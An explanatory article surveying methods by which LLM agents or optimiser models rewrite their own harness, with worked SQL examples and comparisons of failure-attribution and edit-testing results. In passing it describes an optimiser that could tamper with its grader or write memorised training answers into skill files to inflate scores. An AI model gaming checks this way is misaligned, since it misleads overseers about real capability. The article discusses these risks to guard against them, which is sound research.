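# LLM agents that revise their own harness: credit assignment, shortcut learning and forgetting

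## What a harness is and how an agent revises it

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps. At each step, the model reads an observation and chooses an action, such as a search or a command, until it submits an answer or runs out of steps. The model only takes in and returns text, so other software, called the harness, has to assemble its input, run the commands, keep the notes from earlier steps and stop the loop. People have usually written harnesses by hand and improved them by reading through failed attempts and adjusting instructions or tools. Now some agents, or a second model working on their behalf, read the results of past attempts and rewrite the harness without changing the model inside it.

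The main attraction of revising a harness is speed, because an edit to a text file costs little and takes effect on the next task. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* that retraining a model after every session would be prohibitively expensive, and that fine-tuning it on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode its general abilities. Harnesses also need frequent rework, because one that suits a model may suit its successor badly. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Harness Engineering* that developers who adjust harnesses by hand struggle to keep up with new models.

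### The parts of a harness

Definitions of a harness vary in breadth. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the code that determines what to store, retrieve and show to the model. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes the whole software layer around the model, along with the sandbox in which commands run and the permissions that limit them. For an agent that revises itself, the important distinction is which parts it may edit. On that view, the harness is everything around a fixed model that can change without retraining: prompts, memory, skills, tools and control code. The optimiser is the model or agent that reads past results and proposes edits to these parts.

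Take an agent that answers questions about a motor-racing database. A user asks in plain English which driver scored the most points in 2009, and the agent has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, that returns the right rows. Its harness might look like this at the start:

| Part | In the SQL agent | A possible edit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: standing instructions for every task | "Inspect the database, then submit one SQL query" | Add "check how a column stores dates before filtering on it" |
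| Tools: functions the model can call | A schema lookup that lists tables and columns | Return a few sample rows from each table as well |
| Skills: files of know-how for a kind of task | A page on how to join two tables | Add a section on averages and missing values |
| Control code: the program that runs the loop | A retry rule: if a query raises an error, show the error to the model and let it try again | Retry when a query returns no rows, too |
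| Memory: notes from earlier tasks | Empty | Add a note on which table holds drivers' points |

A harness can also be divided in other ways. Lin and colleagues use seven types of component, separating a tool's description from its code and adding middleware (code that runs between the model's steps) and the settings of any helper agents. They keep each component in its own file so that a developer can see and undo an edit. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, sort the parts by job: managing context, controlling the loop, acting on the environment, and verifying work before the agent stops. The SQL agent has almost nothing for verifying its work. Its retry rule catches a query that crashes, but not one that runs and answers the wrong question.

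The grader has to stay outside the harness, because an optimiser with access to the grader could raise the score by changing it. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want grading scripts and logs kept in read-only storage that the optimiser cannot reach. In the text-to-SQL tasks that Chen and colleagues use, the agent explores a read-only database from a command line, writes its query to a file and submits it, all within twenty calls to the model. The grader then runs the query and compares the rows with those of a hidden reference query. The agent learns only whether it succeeded, and only after the attempt is over. This is called terminal feedback.

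### The update rule

Chen and colleagues put the whole idea in one line:

$$c_{t+1} = f(c_t, H_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the harness after step $t$, and $H_t$ is the experience so far: the tasks, the agent's trajectories on them, and the resulting success or failure signals. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with its observations, actions, tool calls and final output. The function $f$ is the optimiser, and $c_0$ is the seed harness, which the agent has before any self-revision. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, do not appear in the rule because they stay fixed.

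In practice, the optimiser is usually a language model, so the same harness and history can produce different edits on different runs. Most methods also give it only part of the history, such as the latest batch of attempts or a summary of them. The rule also doesn't specify which model does the editing. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish agents whose own model diagnoses and patches the harness from agents that rely on an outside coding model, which they consider necessary when the working model is small or specialised.

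The update rule is silent about what a good edit is. For that, Shah and Kathrotia set a constrained goal, which in similar notation reads:

$$\max_c \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[K] \le B, \quad G(c, c_0) = 1$$

$R$ is 1 if the agent solves a task and 0 if it fails, $K$ is the number of tokens of text the model processes on the task, and $B$ is a budget for $K$. The gate $G$ equals 1 only if the edited code runs and the new harness does at least as well as the starting one on tasks held back for checking. Much of the difficulty in revising a harness arises because $R$ is averaged over all the tasks the agent may meet, while the optimiser has only a small sample of them.

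### One cycle of revision

Suppose the SQL agent attempts forty practice questions with its seed harness and fails fourteen. The optimiser reads the fourteen trajectories and looks for recurring causes. In five, the agent submitted a query that ran without error but returned no rows. In four, it took drivers' points from the `constructorStandings` table, which holds the totals of racing teams. The remaining five have little in common, and some may be chance errors that would not recur on a second try.

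The optimiser now proposes extending the retry rule to cover empty results and adding a line to the skill file about where to find drivers' points. To test this candidate harness, the agent reruns the forty questions and runs others that were not used in the diagnosis. A careful developer will also have the edits inspected before paying for these runs, in case the optimiser has copied answers into a file.

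If the candidate does better, it replaces the current harness, and the system saves a snapshot, a complete copy that it can restore later. If the candidate does worse, the system discards the edits and keeps the old harness. The next cycle then starts from fresh attempts. Some systems, such as HarnessEvolve, work through practice tasks in batches and save each accepted version, while Meta-Harness keeps the code and logs of every candidate it has evaluated for the optimiser to consult.

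### Rewriting shared files and adding memories

An optimiser can store a lesson by rewriting a file that the agent reads on every task, or by adding a note that the agent retrieves only when it seems relevant.

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs a prompt on a small batch of tasks, then has a model read the trajectories, scores and error messages and describe what went wrong. The prompt is rewritten accordingly, and GEPA keeps the new version only if it scores higher on the same batch. It picks the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one task in a separate selection set, so a prompt that is unusually good at some tasks remains a candidate even if its average score is mediocre.

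*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons from past tasks. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer, and distils the attempt into memory items. Each item has a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself, which is a strategy drawn from a success or a warning drawn from a failure. On a new task, the agent finds the most similar past tasks by comparing their texts numerically, and adds the items from those tasks to its instructions.

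ReasoningBank has no accept-or-discard step of the kind described above. It simply adds the new items to the store.

Chen and colleagues fitted both methods to the same SQL agent. The seed prompt marks the main body of instructions, which GEPA rewrites, and a slot at the end. ReasoningBank leaves the body unchanged and fills the slot with the one stored item most similar to the current question. After practice on a motor-racing database, GEPA's prompt included advice to prefer the table `results` to `constructorStandings`. The agent reads that advice on every later task, even a question about hospital patients, where neither table exists. If ReasoningBank stored the same advice, the agent would normally see it only for questions similar to the original one. But this set-up has no minimum similarity, so the agent receives the closest item even when nothing in the store is relevant.

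Both routes change the harness, since memory is part of it, and a single system can use both. The version of Meta-Harness that Chen and colleagues tested can edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the control code together.

### From reflections to whole harnesses

The components of this approach date from 2023. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent writes a short reflection after a failed attempt and reads it before trying the task again, keeping at most three reflections. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent that saves working programs in a skill library and retrieves the relevant ones for new tasks. Prompt optimisers search for better instructions but leave the code around the prompt unchanged. OPRO (2023) shows a model earlier attempts with their scores and asks for a better one, TextGrad (2024) revises a text using written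 criticism, and GEPA followed in 2025. Other systems, including Gödel Agent (2024) and the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), let an agent rewrite its own code. In 2026 several groups began working on the harness as a whole. In Meta-Harness (Lee and colleagues, 2026), the optimiser is a coding agent that searches through the code and logs of all earlier attempts. Lee and colleagues think this became practical only after coding agents improved markedly around the start of the year. The term "harness engineering" is also recent. Fowler (2026) wrote in *Fragments* in July that nobody at a software developers' retreat early in the year had heard of it, and that the next retreat gave it a whole session.

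### Training, validation and test tasks

A developer who wants to know whether the revised SQL agent is better needs three separate sets of tasks. The optimiser reads the agent's trajectories on the training tasks and proposes edits. Validation tasks are used to accept or reject edits, or to choose among several finished harnesses. Test tasks are used for neither purpose, and the developer runs them only after the harness is final, to report how good it is.

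Training scores mislead because the optimiser has seen those questions and may have seen the answers. Validation scores can mislead even if the optimiser never reads the validation questions. If the system tries forty harnesses and keeps the one with the best validation score, some of the winner's lead will be luck, because a harness that happened to suit those particular questions was more likely to win. The more candidates the system compares, the more luck there is in the best score. Only tasks that influenced neither the edits nor the choice of harness give a fair estimate.

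Papers differ in how many of these sets they use and what they call them. Agrawal and colleagues divide what they call the training set into one part for feedback and another for selection, and the second part serves as a validation set. Lee and colleagues use a single "search set" to inform the optimiser and to score candidates, and keep the test results hidden from the optimiser. Jiang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessEvolve*, keep all three sets separate.

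### Three ways revision fails

Jiang and colleagues name three problems that make self-revising agents unreliable: failures of credit assignment, shortcut learning and catastrophic forgetting.

Credit assignment means working out what caused a result. Shinn and colleagues identified it as a difficulty for agents that reflect on their own mistakes. Suppose the SQL agent looks up the schema, chooses the team table instead of the driver table, writes a query, gets an error, repairs the query twice and submits it, and the grader marks it wrong. The wrong table caused the failure, but the errors and repairs take up most of the trajectory, and an optimiser that reads it may well conclude that the agent needs better advice on SQL syntax. A similar problem arises when the optimiser judges its own edits to the harness. If it changes the prompt, the lookup tool and the retry rule in the same round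 and the score rises by two questions, it cannot tell from the score which edit helped, or whether one of them did harm that the others made up for.

Shortcut learning means raising the score on training tasks by memorising answers or patterns that do not carry over to other tasks. For example, if an agent keeps failing a training question about the number of races in 2009, the optimiser might write the answer, 17, into the skill file. The training score goes up, but the agent is no better at answering the same question about 2010, and may be worse if the model takes 17 as a hint. Jiang and colleagues describe a milder form, in which the optimiser adds so many worked examples from the training tasks that the prompt becomes long and specific to those tasks.

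Forgetting means that new edits undo earlier abilities. Suppose the SQL agent moves from the racing database to one of hospital records. The optimiser adds notes on patients and laboratory tests to the skill file and shortens the racing notes to make room, deleting the line about drivers' points. When a racing question comes in later, the agent queries the wrong table again.

An agent can forget what it has learned even when the model's weights are frozen. In research on neural networks, forgetting happens when training on a new task alters the weights that an old task relied on. Freezing the weights prevents this, but the agent's behaviour also depends on the harness, which holds everything the agent has learned since the seed harness. An edit can delete an old lesson, compress it into something too vague to use, or add a new rule that contradicts it. Edits can also damage abilities the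 agent had from the start. For example, if the seed agent sensibly asks the user what an ambiguous question means, a later rule to "always run a query before replying" can stop it from asking, and the agent then does worse on such questions than it did before any revision.

Adding notes to a store instead of rewriting a file removes one of these causes, because old notes survive. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Voyager's skill library alleviated catastrophic forgetting. But a note helps only if the agent retrieves it, and the agent may instead retrieve a newer note about a similar-looking question. If the model is frozen, restoring a snapshot of the harness also restores the agent's earlier behaviour, apart from randomness in the model's output, but the agent loses whatever it has learned since the snapshot.

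## Finding the step that caused a failure

Terminal feedback, a single pass or fail, carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a failed attempt took thirty steps and exactly one was at fault, with each equally likely. Identifying that step takes $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits, or the answers to about five yes-or-no questions. The "fail" provides none of this information, because it would be the same whichever step was at fault.

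The missing information has to come from the trajectory, which is hard to read because errors carry over into later steps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a team of agents that had to count the films appearing in two top-ten lists. One agent fetched a table of rankings at step 12. Another read the table at step 16 and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was ranked tenth, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. Researchers call a step like step 16 the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

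### Comparing a failure with a successful run

HarnessEvolve looks for the decisive error by comparing the failed run with a successful one. Before any revision starts, it gives the agent the question and correct answer for every training task and allows up to five attempts at each. A separate evaluation agent inspects each attempt and rejects it if the agent restated the answer instead of calling tools and reasoning from their results. The first attempt to pass becomes the task's reference trajectory. If all five fail, the optimiser has to diagnose the failure from the failed run alone.

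During revision, the optimiser compares the failed run with its reference and looks for the first step where the agent acted differently. It treats this step as the likely root cause, since later differences may only be consequences of it. It then briefly records the error's severity, its cause (such as a missing argument in a tool call) and a suggested fix.

In an invented example, an agent runs twice on the question of which driver scored the most points in 2009. In the reference run, the agent has the answer, Jenson Button.

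| Step | Failed run | Reference run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the tables | Lists the tables |
| 2 | Looks up the columns of `constructorStandings` | Looks up the columns of `results` |
| 3 | Adds up points by driver from that table and gets an error, because it has no driver column | Joins `results` to `races` and adds up each driver's points for 2009 |
| 4 | Joins the table to `results` to get drivers' names; the query returns Rubens Barrichello | Sees that the query returns Jenson Button and submits it |
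| 5 | Submits the query and fails | |

The runs diverge at step 2. The choice of the team table led to the error message at step 3, which is the most visible sign of trouble. The repair at step 4 then credited every driver with his team's points, so Button tied with his team-mate Barrichello, and the query happened to return the wrong one. The optimiser might record a severe error, give the cause as "team totals used for drivers' points", and suggest naming the right table in the skill file.

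The optimiser next groups the records from a batch of tasks by cause, so that one edit can address several failures. In the revision cycle described earlier, the fourteen failures would form a group of five for empty results, one of four for the team table and perhaps five groups of one. Each group includes some representative failed runs and a combined suggestion for a fix, and the optimiser prioritises large or severe groups. Jiang and colleagues deliberately keep the groups of one, because common clustering methods force every case into a fixed number of groups and can hide a rare but serious error in a larger group. However, a lone failure may have been bad luck, leaving nothing for an edit to fix.

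A run that starts from the answer also differs from one the agent could have produced without it. An agent that knows the answer is "Button" can try one table after another until it finds "Button", and the evaluation agent may well accept this as legitimate work. The optimiser might also copy known answers into the harness.

*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using successes that occur naturally. Its system, RiseHarness, runs each task several times and picks out "flipping tasks", which the same agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails. It then pairs a success with a failure. The success shows that the agent can do the task unaided, but the method doesn't work on tasks the agent always fails, where a known answer would help most.

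RiseHarness also checks whether the harness was at fault. A difference between two runs doesn't prove that the harness lacks something, because the model may have ignored correct feedback from the harness. RiseHarness therefore records what the harness did internally, such as whether it ran a command the model requested and whether it returned the full output. If the SQL agent's harness had already warned that a query returned no rows, adding the same warning would probably achieve little.

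### How much the references and grouping helped

Jiang and colleagues removed parts of HarnessEvolve one at a time and measured accuracy on CloudCoreNetwork-QA, an in-house set of questions and database queries about telecoms networks. The full system reached 86.9%. Accuracy fell to 57.8% without reference trajectories, and to 68.6% without grouping, when the optimiser worked directly from the individual records.

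The seed harness scored 43.4% in the same setting, so the optimiser still improved the harness by reading only failed runs. But it did worse than all three rival methods, which scored between 59.3% and 65.3%. HarnessEvolve's lead on this dataset therefore depended on its references.

The test covers one dataset and one model. It measures only how good the final agent was, so it doesn't show how often the first divergence was the real error. Removing the successful reference runs also removes the correct answer from the diagnosis. Separating the two effects would require a version where the optimiser is given the answer but no successful run.

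Separate evidence suggests that better diagnosis leads to better harnesses. Deng and colleagues replaced the failure analysis in Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from trajectories into skill files, with their own method, DeFA. They used 100 spreadsheet tasks to revise the skills and another 100 to test them, with two models and two kinds of starting skill. Test accuracy was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original Trace2Skill. With only 100 test tasks, a six-point gain could be due to chance, but accuracy rose in all four comparisons. DeFA needs no reference run, so it is possible to improve a diagnosis without one.

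### Failure signatures, reports and full histories

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, have no reference runs either and rely more on the details of the grader's verdict. For each failed attempt, their system writes a three-part signature:

$$\phi = (c, q, m)$$

Here $c$ is why the grader rejected the attempt, $q$ is how the agent's behaviour contributed to that rejection, and $m$ is the general pattern of behaviour, such as repeating a failed command. Two failures go into the same group only if all three match exactly.

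Two examples from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, show why the grader's reason for a failure is not enough. An agent running MiniMax M2.5 explored a dataset at length and stopped without writing the answer file. An agent running Qwen3.5 wrote the required script, repeatedly failed to edit it, and finally deleted it. In both cases the required file was missing at the end, but the MiniMax agent needed an instruction to create its output early, while the Qwen agent needed a better way to recover from failed edits. The final harnesses included these changes.

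The system ranks groups by their size and by how likely a change to the harness is to help. The optimiser can pass over a group if the task is too hard for the model. Exact matching makes the grouping predictable, but it depends on consistent labels. If the system described the same behaviour in two ways, it would split one problem into two groups.

In Agentic Harness Engineering, Lin and colleagues use a separate agent, called the Agent Debugger, for diagnosis. The system runs each task at least twice and stores the trajectories in a folder, with one message per file. The Agent Debugger searches this folder and writes a report on each task, explaining the root cause of a failure or what made a success work. If a task has both passing and failing runs, the Agent Debugger can compare them. The optimiser starts from a summary of all the reports and can check them against the original trajectories.

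Meta-Harness has no separate diagnosis stage. Its optimiser searches the saved code, scores and full trajectories of earlier harnesses and decides what went wrong. It can build on any of those harnesses. A typical run tries about sixty harnesses over twenty rounds. Evaluating one harness can produce up to ten million tokens of logs, too much to read in full, so the optimiser chooses which files to open. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round.

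Lee and colleagues argue that harness optimisers need this much detail because a decision about what to store in memory, for example, may cause a failure many steps later, and a summary can easily omit the link. They tested this by limiting what the optimiser could read while it designed harnesses for text classification, in which a model learns to label texts from examples shown one at a time.

| What the optimiser could read | Median accuracy of its harnesses | Best accuracy |
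|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full trajectories | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Adding summaries barely raised the median score, and the best harness found with them scored lower than the best found without them. The typical harness designed with full trajectories beat the best one from either restricted version. These scores come from the tasks that guided the search, not from new ones, and labelling a text takes far fewer steps than most agent tasks. Still, the result supports Lin and colleagues' decision to keep the original trajectories alongside the reports.

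More text can also make a diagnosis worse. According to *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), irrelevant material in long trajectories makes it harder for a model to tell the first error from its consequences. This is compatible with the Meta-Harness result, because the optimiser there chooses which files to open instead of receiving a whole trajectory at once.

### How accurately models find the faulty step

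Researchers have tested this kind of diagnosis separately from harness revision. The best-known benchmark, *Who&When* (2025), contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, with the decisive error marked in each. Its successor, *Who&When Pro* (2026), has 12,326, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error, so the step at fault is known.

Deng and colleagues compared eight methods on all of Who&When and on 300 text-based runs from Who&When Pro, using three recent models: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The table gives the range across the three models for four of the methods.

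| Method | How it searches | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Who&When Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Reads the whole run and names a step | 15–18% | 61–73% | 68–72% |
| Step by step | Judges each step in order | 22–27% | 59–61% | 66–72% |
| Binary search | Repeatedly picks the half that contains the error | 32–38% | 61–65% | 64–70% |
| DeFA | Maps which steps used which earlier results, then traces errors back | 49–53% | 69–72% | 76–80% |

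A model that reads a whole Who&When run at once usually gets close to the error but seldom identifies the exact step. DeFA does better by tracing how information passes between steps. When Deng and colleagues hid these links from the model making the final choice but kept the candidate steps the same, exact accuracy with GLM-5.2 fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

Accuracy is also low in other tests on Who&When. The best version of the method in *FALAT* (2026) found the exact step in 46.0% of runs by automatically generated teams of agents, but in only 29.1% of runs by hand-built teams. In *ReCast* (2026), three recent models judging step by step scored between 11% and 32% on runs from Who&When and another benchmark, TraceElephant.

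Accuracy also drops sharply as runs get longer. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. Many agents work for longer, and the 1,140 failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026) average 156 steps.

Scores on Who&When Pro are much higher partly because its runs are short, averaging 7.5 steps. The inserted errors may also be too easy to spot. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a classifier that read the agent's reasoning one step at a time found the faulty step in 95 to 100% of runs from the two agent systems that record reasoning. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of runs from one of these systems. If the wording of a single step reveals the error, a method can score well without determining what caused the failure.

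Identifying the cause of a failure is harder than finding the step that led to it. On Who&When Pro, DeFA chose the right type of error in only 34 to 41% of runs. HarnessEvolve and Self-Harness group failures by cause, so an optimiser in either system may find the right step and still write the wrong fix.

Some of the low scores may reflect the benchmarks more than the models. According to *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a failure often has several plausible causes, and much of the earlier pessimism about language models came from benchmarks that accept only one. In the invented SQL run, one annotator might blame the choice of table at step 2 and another the careless repair at step 4, and either diagnosis could lead to a useful edit.

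Sometimes the task itself is at fault, for example if the grader expects the wrong answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* tests whether models can tell such cases from genuine agent failures in software engineering. The best set-up, in which GPT-5.2 Codex could run code and tests, agreed with human judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task. An optimiser that did the same would leave real weaknesses in the harness unfixed.

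### Replaying a run with one step corrected

HarnessEvolve assumes that the first divergence from a successful run is probably the mistake, but there is often more than one way to do a task. Suppose the reference run takes drivers' points from the final standings in `driverStandings`, while the failed run adds up the points from each race in `results`. Both methods work. If the failed run then forgets to filter by year, the runs first diverge at the choice of table, and the optimiser may write a rule against a valid method.

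A better test is to go back to the suspected step, correct it and let the agent continue. The effect of correcting step $t$ is:

$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ unchanged})$$

The probabilities of success with and without the correction both refer to fresh continuations from the same point. Estimating them takes several replays, because agents sometimes recover from a mistake by luck. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time with the correction and 40% without it, a single successful replay is only weak evidence that the step mattered.

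*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that researchers should run such tests before claiming that something in an agent's history caused its failure. It lists several methods that already do so. DoVer (2025) goes back to a saved step, edits a plan or message and resumes the run. CausalFlow (2026) replaces a step and reruns the later steps where possible. REFLECT (2026) inserts a message that repairs the suspected error and compares the result with the results of placebo messages and of repairs at the wrong step. Causal Agent Replay (2026) keeps the earlier actions fixed and reruns the rest many times to estimate the chance of success, although its developer has validated it only on two artificial models.

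None of these methods comes with a measurement of how faithfully it restores the original run, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how restoration can go wrong. They saved a simulated environment at 24 points and compared restored copies with the original run. The environment's tools failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. Copies made from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points with the 5% failure rate and at 20 with the 20% rate. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and saving it as well removed the differences.

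The experiment shows that developers should check restored copies against the original run as well as against each other. It doesn't show how often poor restoration leads to a wrong diagnosis, because it used a fixed program instead of a language model and the final grade was the same every time.

Replaying is easy for the SQL agent because its queries leave the database unchanged. It is harder for an agent that has deleted a file, because editing the record to remove the deletion won't bring the file back. The replay has to start from a snapshot taken before the mistake. Models hosted by an outside company may also respond differently to identical input, in which case the developer has to compare success rates over many replays.

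HarnessEvolve could use the same test. It would keep the failed run up to the first divergence, substitute the action from the reference run, and let the agent continue without knowing the answer. Replaying each of fourteen failures five times with the correction and five times without it would take 140 partial runs, compared with forty full runs for the original batch. A developer might reasonably save the test for the largest groups of failures, or for edits that would affect every task.

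Even if a replay confirms which step was the decisive error, the best harness edit may be at a different step. The invented SQL run would have succeeded if the agent had chosen the right table at step 2, or if a check before submission had detected that two drivers tied for first place. That check might also catch mistakes unrelated to choosing tables.

### Diagnosis without known answers

HarnessEvolve needs the correct answer to every training task. RiseHarness, Self-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering can work with only a grader that reports success or failure. A developer who can identify successful runs could also train a detector on them to flag unusual steps in failed runs. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes a detector trained on 103 successful runs. But *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that such a detector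 learns only what successful runs look like. It may therefore flag an unusual route that would have worked.

Often there is no grader. For this case, *Evolving Agents in the Dark* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Retrospective Harness Optimization (RHO). The agent solves a selection of its past tasks again, several times each, and checks its attempts for mistakes and for places where they disagree. It uses what it finds to write several candidate harnesses, then compares their results in pairs to decide which it prefers.

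RHO raised the success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, from 59% to 78% in a single round, according to the project page for *Retrospective Harness Optimization*. It gained 5 and 8 percentage points on two other benchmarks. Meta-Harness, which unlike RHO used correct answers, reached 62% on SWE-Bench Pro when also limited to one round. That comparison favours RHO, since Meta-Harness normally learns from many rounds of earlier candidates. Still, RHO's gains show that an agent can find useful improvements without being told which of its attempts succeeded.

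Other methods use similar substitutes for a grader. In *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026), a model picks the better of two outputs. A single comparison is unreliable, so the system keeps a history of comparisons to guide later edits. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a system that revises its harness by comparing the agent's behavior across runs, also without information about which run was correct.

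All these methods have trouble with errors that the agent makes every time. If the SQL agent only sometimes takes drivers' points from the team table, its answers will disagree and reveal the problem. But if it always uses that table, its answers may all agree, and a model that makes the same mistake will probably approve them. Even a few questions with known answers would expose the error.

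## Telling which edit changed the score

An edit based on a good diagnosis may still fail. When the optimiser makes several edits in one round, the new score doesn't show which of them helped and which hurt. It also doesn't show whether the agent used them all. The SQL agent, for example, may never have opened the skill file that the optimiser changed.

Testing each edit separately would largely show which one changed the score, but every test requires a full set of attempts. Optimisers therefore often make several edits per round, and developers look for ways to get evidence of each edit's effect with less testing.

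### Predictions that the next round can check

Agentic Harness Engineering requires the optimiser to predict the effect of every edit before the next round of attempts. Lin and colleagues start from a seed harness whose only tool is a command line and which has no skills, middleware or memory. With a seed already tuned to the benchmark, they could not have told whether a gain came from the seed or from the revisions. The components are in separate files and the optimiser commits each edit separately in Git, so the system can undo one edit without undoing the others.

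For each edit, the optimiser writes an entry in a file called the change manifest. The entry lists the failures that prompted the edit, their root cause, the files changed, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. It also explains why the optimiser made the change in, say, a tool rather than the prompt.

In the next round, the agent attempts all 89 benchmark tasks twice with the edited harness. The system compares the results with those of the previous round, checks them against the manifest and reverts edits whose predicted fixes did not appear. The Agent Debugger then writes its reports. The optimiser reads these reports and the verdicts on its earlier edits, then makes new edits with new predictions. The reversals and new edits take effect together, so the next score combines their effects.

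The manifest cannot separate the effects of two edits that are predicted to improve the same tasks. On a task called `path-tracing`, the agent kept producing the correct image and then deleting it while tidying up, so the grader found no file. The optimiser added a prompt rule against resetting finished work, and a guard in the command-line tool that blocks commands that would delete an output the agent has already checked. The manifest listed the same four tasks as predicted improvements for both edits. On the next round, `path-tracing` went from zero successes in two attempts to two in two, which confirmed both predictions. The trajectories suggest that the guard was responsible, because in both successful runs the agent tried to delete the image despite the new rule and the guard stopped it.

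### How accurate the predictions were

Lin and colleagues compared the optimiser's predictions with the results of nine rounds. The table includes the scores that random predictions would have achieved.

| Prediction | Predictions that came true | At random | Actual changes it foresaw | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would start to pass | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks that would start to fail | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

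The optimiser predicted about half of the fixes that occurred, roughly five times as many as random guessing would, but two thirds of the fixes it predicted never happened. It did much worse on regressions, meaning tasks that an edit breaks. Only 5 of its 43 predicted regressions occurred, and it failed to predict another 40. Lin and colleagues conclude that the system is reliable on fixes and blind to regressions, which is generous about the fixes. A likely reason for the difference is that the optimiser designs an edit around a few failures it has just studied, while the edit could break any task that currently passes.

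A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the edit caused the fix. The check compares whole rounds, so one edit can get credit for a fix that another edit made, and with two attempts per task some results will change by chance. Predictions can also miss fixes. After the optimiser added 68 lines of general rules to the prompt, the agent began to solve a database-recovery task reliably and kept doing so in every later round. The manifest had not listed that task, but the trajectories suggest that the new rules helped. A system that credits an edit only with its predicted fixes will undervalue edits that help more widely than expected.

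### Two edits that help alone but not together

Edits can also affect each other. Suppose the SQL agent's optimiser proposes these two:

- **Retry rule:** if a query returns no rows, the control code tells the agent to rewrite it.
- **Data check:** before submitting, the agent runs a query that looks for duplicate or missing entries.

Each edit fixes some failures when used alone. But the data check normally returns no rows, because most tables have no duplicates or gaps. With both edits in place, the control code treats this healthy result as an error and tells the agent to rewrite its check, again and again, until the agent has used up its twenty calls. Four runs on the same forty questions could give these results:

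| | Without data check | With data check |
|---|---|---|
| **Without retry rule** | 26 correct | 29 correct |
| **With retry rule** | 30 correct | 26 correct |

The retry rule adds four correct answers and the data check adds three, so if their effects were independent, the pair would reach 33. The interaction is the difference between the actual result and this expectation:

$$I = S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0 = 26 - 30 - 29 + 26 = -7$$

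Here $S_0$ is the score with neither edit, $S_A$ is the score with only edit A, $S_B$ is the score with only edit B, and $S_{AB}$ is the score with both.

All four runs are needed to show how the edits interact. An optimiser that introduces both edits at once scores 26 both before and after, and will probably discard two useful ideas. If it adds each edit separately to the old harness, both look helpful and it may keep both. If it starts with both edits and removes one at a time, the score rises each time, so both look harmful. With all four results, the developer can see that the edits clash, read the trajectories to find out why, and exempt data checks from the retry rule.

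The number of combinations doubles with each edit. Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten edits on forty questions would take 40,960 attempts. It is more practical to test pairs of edits that act at the same point in a run, such as two that both affect what happens after a query. Testing a pair takes four runs, one for each combination, and these need repeating because a difference of three or four questions may be chance.

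### Which parts of the harness carried the gain

Lin and colleagues ran part of such a test on their finished harness. They put its memory, tools, middleware and system prompt into the seed harness, each on its own. The table gives the change in success rate from the seed, in percentage points. It does not show the benchmark's four easy tasks as a separate group.

| Part added to the seed | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
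|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | +5.6 | +5.4 | +11.6 |
| Tools | +3.3 | +9.1 | −5.0 |
| Middleware | +2.2 | +3.6 | −1.7 |
| System prompt | −2.3 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| All four | +7.3 | +10.0 | +1.6 |

Memory, tools and middleware each raised the score on their own, and the system prompt lowered it. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness gained only 7.3. The prompt's loss explains part of the gap, since including it brings the sum down to 8.8. The clearest sign that the components interact is on the hard tasks, where memory alone gained 11.6 points and the full harness gained 1.6. According to Lin and colleagues, the memory, middleware and prompt all push the agent to verify its work before finishing, so together they make it repeat checks and waste steps on long tasks. The optimiser was maximising the average score over all tasks, most of which are of medium difficulty, so fixing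 this would have raised that average only slightly.

The test doesn't show that deleting the new prompt would improve the full harness. The prompt's 79 lines of working rules depend partly on the other components, so they may help alongside the new tools even if they don't help in the seed. To find out, Lin and colleagues would have had to remove the prompt from the full harness and rerun the tasks. The 2.3-point change also amounts to only about two of the 89 tasks.

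Some studies test a finished harness by removing parts of it. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) disable suspected shortcuts and rerun the tasks to see how much of the gain disappears.

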